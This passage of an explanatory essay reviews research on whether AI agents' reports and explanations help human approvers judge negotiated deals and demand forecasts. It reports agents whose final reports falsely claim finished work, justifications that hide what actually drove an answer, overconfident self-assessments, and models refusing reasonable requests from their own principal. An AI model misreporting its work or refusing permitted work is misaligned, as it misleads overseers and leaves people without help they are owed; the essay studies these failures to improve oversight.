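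Asking another language model to compare the report with the log may not solve the problem. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich tried this with Claude Haiku 4.5 on claims that simple matching rules couldn't settle, and checked 99 of them by hand. They found no support in the log for 63 of the claims, but the model had accepted 37 of those. The judge in PRESENT was a newer model and did much better. Still, ordinary software can compare a price or a date without a language model.

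Claims of success deserve the most checking. In *AgentSWE* (2026), a test of whether coding agents can build other agents, records contradicted nine final reports, all of which claimed that the work was complete, but none of the 21 reports that admitted failure or unfinished work. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) also found that 69.3% of unfaithful claims overstated what the agent had achieved.

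The buyer also can't count on the agent to supply missing details when asked. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (Li and Shi, 2026) tested 13 models that had to protect a principal's secrets from a counterparty. Three refused so broadly that they turned down reasonable requests from their own principal.

### Reasons for the choice

The correspondence can show that the supplier asked for early payment in three offers, but not that the agent chose 60 days for that reason. The agent might have copied the term from an old contract and found the justification afterwards.

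*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) reviews research on the step-by-step reasoning models write before answering. In one experiment, researchers added a hint such as "the answer is C" to a question and asked the model to justify its choice. Models usually chose C, although they would often have chosen something else without the hint. Their justifications almost never mentioned the hint. A price in a forwarded email could influence the buyer's agent in the same way. Cosentino and colleagues found that opening prices swayed the agents they tested.

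Such experiments don't make written reasons worthless. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, measured whether a model's explanation helps an observer predict what the model will do in a similar case:

1. Give the model a case, such as a patient who may have heart disease, and record its answer and explanation.
2. Choose a real case that differs in at most two details.
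3. Have other models predict the first model's answer to the new case, once without the explanation and once with it.
4. Compare the predictions with the answer the first model actually gives.

The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the observers are right 80% of the time without the explanation and 86% with it, the explanation removes 30% of their errors (0.06/0.20). Across the 18 models in the study, this gain ranged from 11% to 37%. A model's own explanation also helped more than another model's explanation of the same answer, even when the other model was stronger. A model's explanations therefore seem to contain some information about its decisions that an outsider's explanations lack.

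However, 5% to 15% of explanations misled all five models making predictions. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a car should drive on and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It let the car drive on, citing a principle against active intervention. When the men and women changed places, it made the car swerve. An agent could mislead an approver in the same way by explaining a refusal with "I don't go above last year's price" and then going above it for another supplier.

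Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, found that people were also better at predicting GPT-4's answers to follow-up questions after reading its explanations. When language models made the predictions, reasons written after the answer helped about as much as step-by-step reasoning. That is a reason to show approvers a short explanation instead of pages of reasoning. But the questions had yes-or-no answers, which are easier to predict than a price.

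For a negotiating agent, the most useful test may be whether it can accurately report its own priorities. *Self-Interpretability* (2025) estimated how much weight models gave each attribute when choosing between pairs of options, then asked the models to report those weights. For GPT-4o, the correlation between reported and estimated weights was 0.46, rising to 0.71 after training in this kind of reporting. A firm could run the same test by having its agent choose between a few hundred pairs of contracts. If the choices imply that price matters twice as much as the agent says, the approver should put less trust in its explanations of price.

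Reading the reasoning more closely is unlikely to reveal which parts mattered. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) had small models solve mathematics problems and restarted them many times from each step. They measured a step's importance by how much it changed the chance of reaching the same final answer. In one solution, the model twice suspected an error and went back to check, in steps that looked almost identical. One step had no effect on that chance, while the other raised it from about 52% to 94%. Language models that tried to identify the important steps from the text did better than a simple baseline but missed much of what mattered.

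Telling a model to justify itself more thoroughly doesn't help much either. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) describes a test in which DeepSeek-V3.2 had to explain why each of its steps was necessary. It wrote an average of 17.6 steps instead of 12.3, but a measure of how much its answers depended on those steps hardly changed, at 15.4% compared with 14.1%.

Forecasting agents similarly struggle to identify what a forecast depends on. In *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?*, Reber, Reber and colleagues (2026) ran forecasts of the same event many times and looked for cruxes, which are factual questions on which the runs disagreed and which could have changed the conclusion. Models that had to name the cruxes in advance matched them less often than a random shuffle would have. For 59 basketball games, the models had even read the same scouting reports that the forecasts used.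 A single written forecast revealed some of the cruxes but usually missed many.

The buyer's firm could therefore run its demand forecast 20 times and compare the results. If runs that include the spring promotion predict about 1,100 units and runs that leave it out predict about 880, the comparison would show that the forecast depends heavily on the promotion. But if all 20 runs include the promotion, the comparison won't reveal that the forecast depends on this assumption, which the buyer knows to be false.

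### Predictions about the other side

The buyer will soon learn whether the supplier accepts $10.80, but can learn little about the agent's judgement from one answer and more from a record of many predictions. Suppose the agent gave each of 50 offers an 80% chance of acceptance and suppliers accepted 30. Its Brier score would be 0.28, worse than the 0.24 it would have scored by stating 60% every time.

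The agent may overestimate its chances of success. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) reports that a Gemini model succeeded in only 22% of its tasks but, when asked after finishing them, estimated its chance of success at 77% on average. The estimates tended to be most realistic when the model had to look for faults in the work. The buyer might similarly ask the agent why the supplier would refuse before asking how likely the supplier is to accept.

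An agent can predict accurately and still bargain badly. For example, one that offers every supplier $11.00 can correctly predict that most will accept. And if the buyer offers $10.80, nobody finds out whether the supplier would have agreed to $10.50.

A simulation can fill part of this gap. In Zhang, Zhang and colleagues' *TERMS-Bench* (2026), an agent bargains over a price with a simulated counterparty whose limit, urgency and attitude are known to the evaluator. The agent has to state what it believes about all three, and its score is

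belief error = (error about the limit + error about urgency + Brier score for attitude) / 3

The leading models of the 13 tested nearly always reached a deal when one was possible, but they differed in how accurate their beliefs were and how much of the available gain they won. A firm could use such a test before trusting what an agent says about suppliers, although real suppliers don't follow a simulator's rules.

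### Which flaws readers notice

False or incomplete reasoning would do less harm if approvers could spot it. Park, Deng and colleagues tested this in *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) with 800 people recruited online. Each participant saw a picture, a description of a situation, and a model's moral judgement with its reasoning. The reasoning was either sound or flawed by a missing step, a contradiction or an invented detail. Participants said whether the reasoning contained an error and rated their agreement and trust from 1 to 7.

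| Reasoning shown | Participants who reported an error | Agreement | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

Most participants missed the omissions. This is worrying for approvers because the skipped $42 offer was also an omission. Park and colleagues also found that omissions were the most common flaw in unaltered reasoning from six models. People who missed a flaw trusted the model about as much as people who read sound reasoning.

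Tone also affected how carefully people read the reasoning. Participants reported an error in 40.5% of cases when the wording was confident and in 47.0% when it was neutral. These averages appear to include explanations without errors, so part of the difference may be due to fewer false alarms, but the effect was largest for omissions. Agreement and trust hardly changed with tone. A firm that surveyed its approvers about trust would therefore not notice that words such as "definitely" had made them less alert.

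Moral judgements about pictures are very different from decisions about supply contracts, and a buyer who knows the supplier may notice omissions that a stranger wouldn't. On the other hand, Park and colleagues asked every participant directly whether the reasoning contained an error, which approvers usually aren't asked.

Models that check reasoning also miss omissions. When asked a general question about errors, the six models found only 30% to 68% of the omissions. In a further test, asking specifically about omissions raised detection to 90%, but the checker then also flagged half of the sound explanations, which would lead a buyer to doubt every second good proposal.

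### Facts from the log, reasons as claims

An approval request should take the terms and the sequence of past offers from a log, not from the agent's account. The software that sends and receives the messages should write this log, and the agent shouldn't be able to edit it. The request should also compare the user's instructions with what the agent did. For the $43 deal, the entries "Instruction: offer $42 first" and "Offers of $42 sent: none" would have exposed the problem.

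A log is also incomplete. It can show that the agent sent an order but not that the supplier read it, and it won't include phone calls that nobody wrote down.

The agent's reasons are still worth showing because they help people predict what it will do, but they need to be labeled as the agent's claims and should leave out words like "clearly" and "without doubt". A reason often contains a fact that software can look up separately. The buyer's screen could read, "Payment terms in the supplier's four offers: 30, 30, 30 and 90 days. Agent's explanation, not verified: the supplier wants its money early." The buyer would quickly see that the 90-day offer doesn't fit the explanation.

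## Why do explanations often raise agreement without improving judgement?

Labelling a reason as unverified helps only if the buyer then checks it, and people often don't. In several experiments, explanations made people agree with an AI system more often, both when it was right and when it was wrong, so their decisions were no more accurate overall. Researchers disagree about why explanations have this effect.

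### Agreement with right and wrong advice

In early experiments that seemed to show that explanations improve decisions, the AI was far more accurate than the participants, so anything that persuaded people to follow its advice would have raised their scores. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally good. They recruited 1,626 people online. Some classified 50 beer or book reviews as positive or negative, a task on which the AI was 84% accurate. Others answered 20 questions from a law school admission test, on which the AI was 65% accurate. After screening, each version of a task had about 100 participants.

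In one experiment, one group worked alone, and another saw the AI's answer and its confidence. The remaining groups also saw explanations, such as highlighted words that supported the answer. On beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time. Those who saw the AI's answer and confidence were right 89% of the time, and those who also saw highlighted words were right 88% of the time. Explanations made no significant difference on the other tasks either, even when a person had written them.

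These averages combine opposite effects. On the beer reviews and the law school questions, explaining the AI's answer improved accuracy when the AI was right and reduced it when the AI was wrong. For an approver, that would raise both the legitimate approval rate and the unsafe approval rate. On the book reviews, however, when the AI was wrong, people who saw an explanation did 5 points better than those who saw only the AI's confidence. Most people working alone got those reviews right, so Bansal and colleagues suspect that participants noticed the AI's mistakes and learned to rely on it less.

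Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tried to make people think before accepting advice. Their 199 participants looked at pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrates in each. A simulated AI recommended replacements and was right 75% of the time. Some participants saw its advice and explanation immediately. Others saw them only after answering first, waiting 30 seconds, or clicking a button. The table shows how often people picked the right ingredient to remove.

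| | No AI | Advice and explanation shown immediately | Answer, wait or click first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

The extra step prevented some mistakes, but when the advice was wrong, people still did much worse than they did with no AI. Overall accuracy barely changed, which implies that they did slightly worse when the advice was right, at roughly 67% instead of 72%. A firm might accept that trade if bad approvals cost it far more than mistaken refusals. People also tended to handle wrong advice worst when using the designs they trusted and liked most.

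Buçinca and colleagues had no group that saw advice without an explanation, so their results can't show whether the explanations made matters worse. *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020) included such a group in its experiment on two real datasets. AI predictions generally made people more accurate, but the evidence that explanations helped further was inconclusive. Without the prediction-only group, readers would have credited the explanations with the improvement.

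### The effort of checking

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that people weigh the effort of checking against its benefit. If checking an explanation takes as much work as doing the task alone, many people will do neither and accept the answer. Overreliance means agreeing with an AI when it is wrong, so its rate corresponds to the unsafe approval rate.

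The experiments tested this with mazes that had four possible exits. A simulated AI named the right exit 80% of the time, and its explanation was the path it had taken. Whenever the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall. The experiments had 731 participants in total, and some of those described below share data.

| What varied | Participants | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the maze, and whether the path was drawn | 340 | Drawing the path reduced overreliance only in the largest mazes |
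| Path drawn, or written as "left, up, right" | 340 | Less overreliance with the drawn path |
| How obvious the path's error was | 286 | No overreliance when the path turned blue after crossing a wall |
| Bonus of 1 cent or 50 cents per correct maze | 114 | Less overreliance with the larger bonus |
| Pay that people would give up for an explanation | 76 | About 19 more credits out of 100 for a drawn path than for a written one |

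The effect in the largest mazes was 1.74 on the scale of the statistical model, with a 95% credible interval from 0.89 to 2.76, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Vasconcelos and colleagues had also predicted an effect in the medium-sized mazes but did not find one. Only 15 people saw the blue paths. Software that can tell where a path crosses a wall could also withdraw the answer instead of asking a person to catch the error.

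The effort account amounts to a simple rule. An approver checks a proposal if

q × c × b > e

where q is the chance, in the approver's opinion, that the proposal is bad, and c is the chance that checking would reveal this. The benefit to the approver of catching a bad proposal is b, and the effort of checking is e. Suppose one proposal in ten is bad and a check catches 60% of the bad ones. Checking is then worthwhile only if a catch is worth about 17 times the effort. If the agent improves until only one proposal in a hundred is bad, the figure rises to about 167. Approvers should therefore check less as agents get better, even though the remaining errors may be just as expensive.

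The rule also separates the approver's interests from the firm's. In the earlier example, catching a bad proposal saved the firm $2,000, but a buyer who gets none of that money and has forty more proposals to review may reasonably decide not to look closely.

### What the pooled studies show

Meta-analyses combine the results of many experiments. They express each difference in standard deviations so that researchers can compare tasks that are scored differently. By convention, 0.2 standard deviations is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

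In *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues (2022) found that people with explained advice did 0.59 better than people with no advice, but only 0.07 better than people with unexplained advice (95% confidence interval −0.15 to 0.30). The second comparison rests on 11 small studies with 999 observations, and Schemmer and colleagues counted a confidence figure as an explanation. They estimated that the effect in a new study could plausibly lie anywhere between −0.59 and 0.74, so explanations may help a lot in one setting and do harm in another even though the average effect is near zero.

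*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) compared explained with unexplained advice across studies with 7,706 participants and found that explanations produced a small additional gain in task performance. Studies at higher risk of bias tended to report larger gains, so the true gain may be even smaller. Haag found no significant difference between feature attributions, counterfactuals and explanations by example. Some individual experiments, including *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024), do report a benefit.

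The largest of these reviews, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), used a stricter comparison, measuring people working with AI against whichever did better alone, the person or the AI. Across 106 experiments and 370 effects, the combination did worse, with an effect size of 0.23 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39), although it did better than people alone, with an effect size of 0.64. Whether the AI explained its output made no significant difference. This is weaker evidence about explanations than a direct comparison, because experiments with and without them also differed in other ways.

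Whether people or the AI were better at the task mattered much more. When people were better, the combination beat both by 0.46. When the AI was better, the combination did 0.54 worse than the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to overrule the AI. They cite an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues in which an AI was 73% accurate both at spotting fake hotel reviews and at identifying birds. People scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI on the reviews, and 81% alone and 90% with it on the birds.

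Approvers deal with agents that are more capable than most of the systems in these reviews. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, used GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI language model since overtaken by newer ones. On questions where the model was unsure, participants saw its two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. This raised their accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the model's own 37.7%. Their accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points where the model was right and by 5.3 points where it was wrong, though the smaller gain could be chance.

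Xu and colleagues interpret this as overreliance, but their evidence is suggestive at best. They found a significant gain on one set of questions and a non-significant gain on another, which doesn't show that the two gains differ. They also had no group that saw the two answers without explanations. However, the individual cases they examined more closely fit the effort account. The answers helped most when they made checking easier, for example by reducing a long text to one specific claim. On tedious questions, people used wrong answers as a shortcut.

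Participants also tended to choose the first answer listed, even when the second was correct. A buyer shown several deals with equal scores, as suggested earlier, might likewise take the first one.

### What effort doesn't explain

The effort account explains well why an explanation may make no difference. It accounts less well for the results with beer reviews and law school questions. There, explanations led people to accept more wrong answers than a confidence figure did, whereas an explanation that takes too much work to check should leave overreliance unchanged.

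People may treat the explanation itself as a sign that the AI is competent. Buçinca and colleagues think that people rarely study each explanation and instead form a general view of how reliable the AI is. In the rule above, an explanation taken as a sign of competence lowers q, so the approver checks less. The maze experiments provide some evidence against this, because written directions didn't increase overreliance compared with no explanation. However, Vasconcelos and colleagues had deliberately removed features known to raise trust, and a list of forty turns may be less persuasive than a fluent paragraph about the supplier's cash flow.

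The effort account is also rather flexible. To explain the results of Bansal and colleagues, Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that judging reviews was too easy for explanations to save any effort, and that the explanations for the law school questions were too complicated. Both suggestions are plausible, but almost any null result would fit one or the other. To test the account, researchers need to measure effort before they know the outcome.

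Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, put more weight on what happens over time. They argue that repeatedly approving an agent's work wears down the attention and skills a reviewer needs. Their position paper draws on other people's research, and most of the experiments described here lasted under half an hour, too short to confirm or refute this. In a firm with careless approvers, a bonus for catching errors should work within days if effort is the whole problem, but approvers who have lost the skill will miss errors even when they try hard.

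### Checking an offer and checking a forecast

A buyer can compare an offer with the firm's stated limits immediately, but can't compare a forecast of next month's demand with actual demand until the month is over. Under the effort account, whether explanations help depends on what the approver has to check, so the account doesn't necessarily predict that they will help with offers and fail with forecasts.

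| What the approver needs to know | Work without an explanation | Explanation that would save work | Predicted effect on unsafe approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a three-term offer is within the firm's limits | Seconds | None | Hardly any |
| Whether one of 40 contract terms will cause trouble | Read the whole contract | Terms that differ from last year's contract | Clear fall |
| Whether a forecast relies on outdated facts | Search the planning records | The promotions and large customers it includes | Clear fall, if the approver knows the current facts |
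| Whether a forecast will turn out right | Impossible | None | No fall, and a rise if the explanation increases trust |

The three-term offer is like the smallest maze, where drawing the path saved no effort. Software can also check numerical limits by itself, just as it could withdraw an answer whose path crosses a wall. Explanations should therefore help most when the relevant detail is hard to find, easy to judge once found, and impossible for the software to judge alone. The cancelled promotion is such a detail, because the buyer can recognise the mistake in a second once the screen shows the promotion.

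Feature attributions are a harder case. Vasconcelos and colleagues point out that methods such as SHAP don't necessarily indicate whether a prediction is true, and say they don't know whether their account extends to uncertain tasks. A chart that attributes 165 units to "promotion" might remind the buyer of the cancellation, but if it attributes them to "lagged sales, week 52", the buyer has nothing to check, even though the chart may look impressive.

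Approvers probably have an advantage over the participants in these experiments because they have information that the agent lacks, such as what a buyer learned on yesterday's phone call. In the maze, meal and review tasks, the person and the AI had the same information, so the person could catch an error only by reasoning better. Vaccaro and colleagues found gains where people were the better judges, and an approver with private information may be the better judge of one input even if the agent forecasts better overall.

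A firm could test these predictions with proposals that contain known faults. It would start by timing one group of approvers as they looked for the faults with and without each explanation. A second group would then review proposals normally. If the effort account is right, unsafe approvals should fall most for the explanations that saved the first group the most time. If they didn't, even when approvers were offered a substantial bonus for catching faults, effort would not be the main cause. The account would also be less plausible if explanations that contained nothing approvers could check led them to reject more faulty forecasts without rejecting more sound ones.

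### Better explanations, conversation and training

Some researchers think the problem is how experimenters have explained AI output, and that better methods would solve it. The evidence seems to support this for methods that make explanations quicker to check, but not for methods that make them more sophisticated. Bansal and colleagues found that explanations written by a person did not significantly improve accuracy, and Haag found that no type of explanation stood out. Drawing the path instead of describing it did help, even though both versions contained the same information.

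Conversation could make checking quicker, because the approver can ask whether the forecast includes the spring promotion. In *May I Ask a Follow-up Question?*, Zhang, Yang and Li (2023) gave 120 people explanations of three image recognition models. The models gave identical answers in the test, so people could find the most accurate one only by understanding the explanations. Half of the participants then chatted with a human expert they believed was an AI system, while the others read about the explanations for 15 minutes. Conversation improved participants' understanding and their choice of model, but reading improved neither.

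That is good evidence that follow-up questions help people understand explanations. But choosing a good model is a different task from catching a bad proposal. Conversation also increased trust, which could lead people to approve unsafe proposals more often. The approver would also be questioning the agent itself, and some agents misreport their own negotiations.

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) make the best case for training in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, which reanalyses the studies that Vaccaro and colleagues had collected. Only 10 of the 74 papers included conditions in which participants learned the right answer after each case. Without this feedback, people who received AI advice with explanations did 0.31 worse than the better of the person alone and the AI alone. With feedback, they did 0.30 better, though the 95% credible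 interval ran from −0.18 to 0.48. Berger and colleagues conclude that explanations help mainly when people can learn from feedback how reliable the AI is.

None of those studies varied the feedback experimentally, so something else about them may explain the difference. The comparison also doesn't show that explanations add anything to plain advice. In the review tasks of Bansal and colleagues, people received feedback after every answer and outperformed both the AI and people working alone, but they did just as well when the AI gave advice without explanations.

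Feedback is also much harder to provide for forecasts. The typical experiment that Berger and colleagues examined had 30 cases in one session, whereas a planner who signs one forecast a month would need two and a half years to see as many outcomes. The planner would also learn little from each outcome. Suppose the buyer approves the forecast of 1,100 units without noticing that the promotion is off, and expected demand is really 880. With the same spread as before, sales still have about a 55% chance of falling inside the stated range of 850 to 1,350. The buyer would then probably conclude that the forecast was fine.

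Approvers could get feedback within seconds by practising on old forecasts, some with planted faults, such as sales still counted from a cancelled promotion or a lost customer. The firm would have to keep changing the faults, or approvers might learn to look only for cancelled promotions.

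## Do explanations lead people to use forecasts better?

An explanation can persuade a planner to accept a forecast without making the firm's final forecast more accurate. Studies of forecasting software often treat acceptance and accuracy as the same outcome.

### When acceptance improves accuracy

To measure acceptance, researchers often ask people for their own forecast, show them the software's, and let them revise. The weight on advice is how far they move towards the software:

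weight on advice = (first forecast − final forecast) / (first forecast − software's forecast)

A buyer who first guesses 900 units, sees the agent's 1,100 and settles on 1,000 has given the agent a weight of 0.5.

The agent deserves more weight the more accurate it is compared with the buyer. If neither is biased and their errors are unrelated, the typical error of the final forecast is

√(w² × A² + (1 − w)² × B²)

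where w is the weight on advice, A is the agent's typical error and B is the buyer's. Suppose the agent is typically off by 100 units and the buyer by 200. An explanation that raises the weight from 0.5 to 0.8 then lowers the final error from 112 units to 89. If the buyer is the one who is typically off by only 100, and the agent is off by 200, the same explanation raises the error from 112 to 161.

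In many experiments, the software has all the information that participants have and uses it better, so accepting more of its forecasts nearly always makes participants more accurate. This may not be true for an approver who has information the software lacks, such as news that a promotion has just been cancelled.

### What makes people accept a forecast

Early research was mostly about whether people accepted forecasts. According to Gönül and colleagues' summary, *Improving forecast utilization by providing explanations* (2001), a conference paper by Lawrence, Davies and colleagues, compared a technical explanation, which named the forecasting method and the reasons for using it, with a managerial one, which explained what the forecast meant in light of past values. Both kinds increased people's acceptance of the forecasts and their confidence, but neither result shows that the final forecasts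 were better.

Gönül and colleagues then varied the wording of managerial explanations. They gave 116 business students in Turkey 30 charts of weekly share prices, each with a point forecast, a 95% interval and an explanation. The explanations were either short (up to a line and a half) or long (four to five lines), and either confident ("definitely") or tentative ("possibly").

In one example, the explanation attributed a price rise to a new government subsidy, which did not exist, and predicted a drop. Gönül and colleagues had generated the prices artificially and produced the forecasts with a standard smoothing formula. The experiment therefore tested how students respond to plausible stories, and can't show how they would respond to explanations of how the forecasts were actually made.

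| Explanation | Point forecasts changed | Intervals changed | Average change in interval width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short, tentative | 42.0% | 50.7% | 15.9% |
| Long, tentative | 44.7% | 56.3% | 16.9% |
| Short, confident | 42.3% | 57.1% | 16.0% |
| Long, confident | 41.3% | 54.2% | 13.7% |

Neither the length nor the tone of the text had an overall effect on how often students changed the forecasts. The two interacted only for intervals, where students made more changes with the longer text when it was tentative and fewer when it was confident.

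According to the paper's abstract, long, confident explanations were more effective at getting interval forecasts accepted. This claim fits the last column, but students left intervals unchanged most often after short, tentative explanations. The statistical tests treated all 3,480 forecasts as separate observations, although each student supplied 30 of them, so the small differences are probably less significant than they appear. Because every student saw explanations, the experiment can't show whether having one made any difference.

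The difference was much larger between explanations that students considered helpful and those they considered misleading. The 47 students who rated the explanations' usefulness changed 27% of point forecasts in the first group and 55% in the second, and their final forecasts were off by an average of 16% and 27%, respectively. Gönül and colleagues conclude that an explanation's information value matters more than its length or tone.

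The students' ratings can't show that useful explanations lead people to accept forecasts, because the students may have judged the forecast first. A student who already expects the price to fall will probably find an explanation of the fall helpful and leave the forecast unchanged. Erratic prices could also make explanations seem doubtful and forecasts less accurate at the same time. To test whether useful explanations cause acceptance, researchers would have to randomly assign people more or less informative explanations of the same forecast.

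Goodwin, Gönül and Önkal (2013) ran two experiments on how trust affects people's use of interval forecasts, reported in *Antecedents and effects of trust in forecasting advice*. People reported more trust when the software explained its forecasts. Those who trusted the intervals less tended to narrow them, which made the stated probabilities less accurate. If the buyer narrowed the range from 850–1,350 units to 950–1,250, the chance that it contains actual demand would fall from 80% to about 56%. More trust would probably have helped in these experiments, although the link between distrust and narrowing is only a correlation.

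Trust also rose when the software labelled the ends of the range "best case" and "worst case". These labels could raise trust by leading approvers to mistake the ends for hard limits. Önkal, Gönül and De Baets (2019) point out in *Trusting Forecasts* that trust was lower for more erratic data, so people may be most inclined to narrow a range when it needs to be wide.

### Explaining the method

Managers say they want to know how forecasting software works. In *The Risk of Algorithm Transparency*, Haubitz, Lehmann and colleagues (2021) surveyed 450 operations management students, and about 95% also wanted an explanation of how an algorithm arrives at its advice. But when some of these students received one for a simple stock-planning algorithm, they followed its advice less often than those who didn't.

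Haubitz and colleagues then tested whether this depends on how complicated the method is. They had 509 people forecast demand for ten products, before and after seeing an algorithm's forecast. Everybody saw the same numbers. One group learned only that an algorithm had produced them. Another learned that it had averaged demand over the last ten periods, and a third read a description of a neural network, including the calculations needed to reproduce its forecast.

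| | No explanation | Explained as an average | Explained as a neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-rated understanding (1 to 7) | 3.65 | 6.36 | 4.64 |
| Weight on advice | 49.3% | 36.5% | 55.6% |
| Average error of final forecasts, in units | 111 | 135 | 107 |

The people who understood the method best used it least and made the worst forecasts. Demand varied randomly around a constant level, so a plain average was the best possible method. Its error was 66 units, and every group would have done better by copying its forecasts. The difference in error between the neural network group and the group with no explanation could be due to chance.

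People gave the forecast less weight the more they thought its method was too simple, but thinking it too complex made no significant difference. *Keep It Mystic?*, an earlier experiment by Lehmann, Haubitz and colleagues, also found that explaining a simple but optimal algorithm improved understanding but reduced use. A later version of the work on complexity appeared in a journal as *The risk of algorithm transparency* (Lehmann, Haubitz and colleagues, 2022).

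The neural network explanation seems to have increased reliance mainly because people took it as a sign of quality. It might have increased reliance on a bad neural network just as much, but the experiment included only good advice. For a simple method, it might help to explain why simplicity is appropriate, for example by saying, "Sales show no trend or seasonal pattern, so their average is the most accurate forecast." Haubitz and colleagues explained how the average worked but didn't give that reason.

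Readable models don't necessarily influence people more either. In *Are you sure?*, Burkart, Robert and Huber asked 80 people to predict students' grades and then revise their predictions using a model's advice. Participants made no more use of a readable linear model than of an opaque one, with or without explanations. However, the linear model was less accurate, with an average error of 4.64 points compared with 2.90 for the opaque one. The people who received its advice knew its average error, which may have cancelled out any benefit of readability.

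### Showing and editing the parts of a forecast

*Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (Feddersen, 2024) tested explanations that split a forecast into parts. Online workers reviewed two-week sales forecasts for food products, based on real Walmart data. The forecasts came from Prophet, which adds up a level, seasonal patterns and events. In one example, the forecast for Memorial Day was 70 units: a level of 72, minus 28.4 for the time of year, minus 16.5 because it was a Monday, plus 43.1 for the holiday.

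Some participants saw only the forecast, and some also saw its parts. The rest could edit the parts, for instance by dragging the Monday effect up or down. Everyone could change the forecast for individual days.

| | Forecast only | Parts shown | Parts shown and editable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 75 | 77 | 78 |
| Forecasts changed | 86% | 78% | 62% |
| Adjustment volume | 0.38 | 0.25 | 0.32 |
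| Relative error | 1.07 | 1.05 | 1.08 |
| Satisfaction score | 5.13 | 4.74 | 4.31 |

Adjustment volume is the total change people made, divided by the total change that would have made the forecast perfect. Relative error is the final forecast's error divided by the original forecast's error, so a value above 1 means people made the forecast worse, which they did on average with all three designs.

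People who saw the parts of the forecast made smaller changes to it, probably because a dip looks less like a mistake when it is labelled as a Monday effect. Feddersen also considers reasons less favorable to the explanations. The extra detail may have intimidated people, and those who saw only a forecast may have felt they were supposed to change something. The groups may also have differed because workers chose which version to do. The version without explanations was the quickest and so paid best per hour, which may have attracted people who mainly wanted the bonus.

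People who could edit the parts made fewer changes but larger ones. The adjustment volume divided by the share of forecasts changed was about 0.52 for the editable design, 0.44 for the forecast-only design, and 0.32 when the parts were visible but fixed. Redrawing the sales level can shift all 14 days at once, and changing the Monday effect alters every Monday. People with the editable design made four of the five largest adjustments in the experiment, all entirely by editing parts. Their results also varied the most.

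The experiment shows that participants made smaller adjustments when the parts were visible. It only suggests that seeing the parts improved the final forecasts, because the differences in average error were too small to rule out chance.

People who saw only the forecast were the most satisfied. They also gave the highest ratings of their own understanding, even though nobody had explained the model to them. Many of the others commented that they saw the value of the tool but needed more time or training.

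Feddersen calls the experiment a worst case, because participants had no information that Prophet lacked, yet could earn up to $1 per product by improving its forecast. Participants generally did best by approving the forecast unchanged. However, one forecast was visibly too low, and participants improved it considerably. On average, adjustments helped only for products where Prophet was less accurate than a simpler smoothing method.

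These results are evidence against letting planners redraw a model's seasonal curve, but they apply less to a buyer who removes a single promotion because marketing has cancelled it.

### Forecasting with a language model's help

Language models can offer a forecast, give reasons for it and answer questions about both. In *AI-Augmented Predictions*, Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024) asked 991 people to forecast six quantities about five weeks ahead, including the number of migrants reaching Europe by sea and the number of commercial flights operating worldwide. Some participants could consult one of two assistants built on GPT-4-Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023. One assistant was told to reason like an expert forecaster, and the other was told to be overconfident and to ignore how often similar things had happened before. A control group had an older, weaker model that was told not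 to give forecasts.

The error was 24% lower with the expert assistant than in the control group, and 28% lower with the biased one. Without the question about Bitcoin, which had a strong effect on the results, the reductions were 41% and 29%.

The deliberately bad assistant overestimated the number of flights by 46% when asked directly, but people who used it did far better on that question than the control group. Most people have little idea how many flights there are, so even a poor estimate can improve on their guess. A planner who forecasts the same products every month has much less to gain from a rough number. The experiment also can't separate the effect of the assistants' reasons from the effect of their numbers, because the control group received neither.

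*Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (Ming, 2026) reports a pilot study with 30 questions from the betting site Polymarket. Participants worked in teams of three, with or without a language model, but forecast individually. Ming then grouped the participants who had a model by how they had used it. The scores are Brier scores multiplied by 100, so lower is better, and always answering 50% would score 25.

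| Forecaster | People | Score |
|---|---|---|
| People without a model | 35 | 14.7 |
| People who adopted the model's answer | 24 | 10.4 |
| People who used the model to check their own guess | 9 | 31.7 |
| People who reasoned back and forth with the model | 9 | 3.8 |
| Models alone, average of four | – | 5.5 |
| Market price | – | 3.5 |

Overall, people with a model scored about 13.6, only slightly better than people without one and far worse than the models alone. Even those who adopted the model's answer did worse than the weakest of the four models, which scored 7.1, so they can't have copied its answers exactly.

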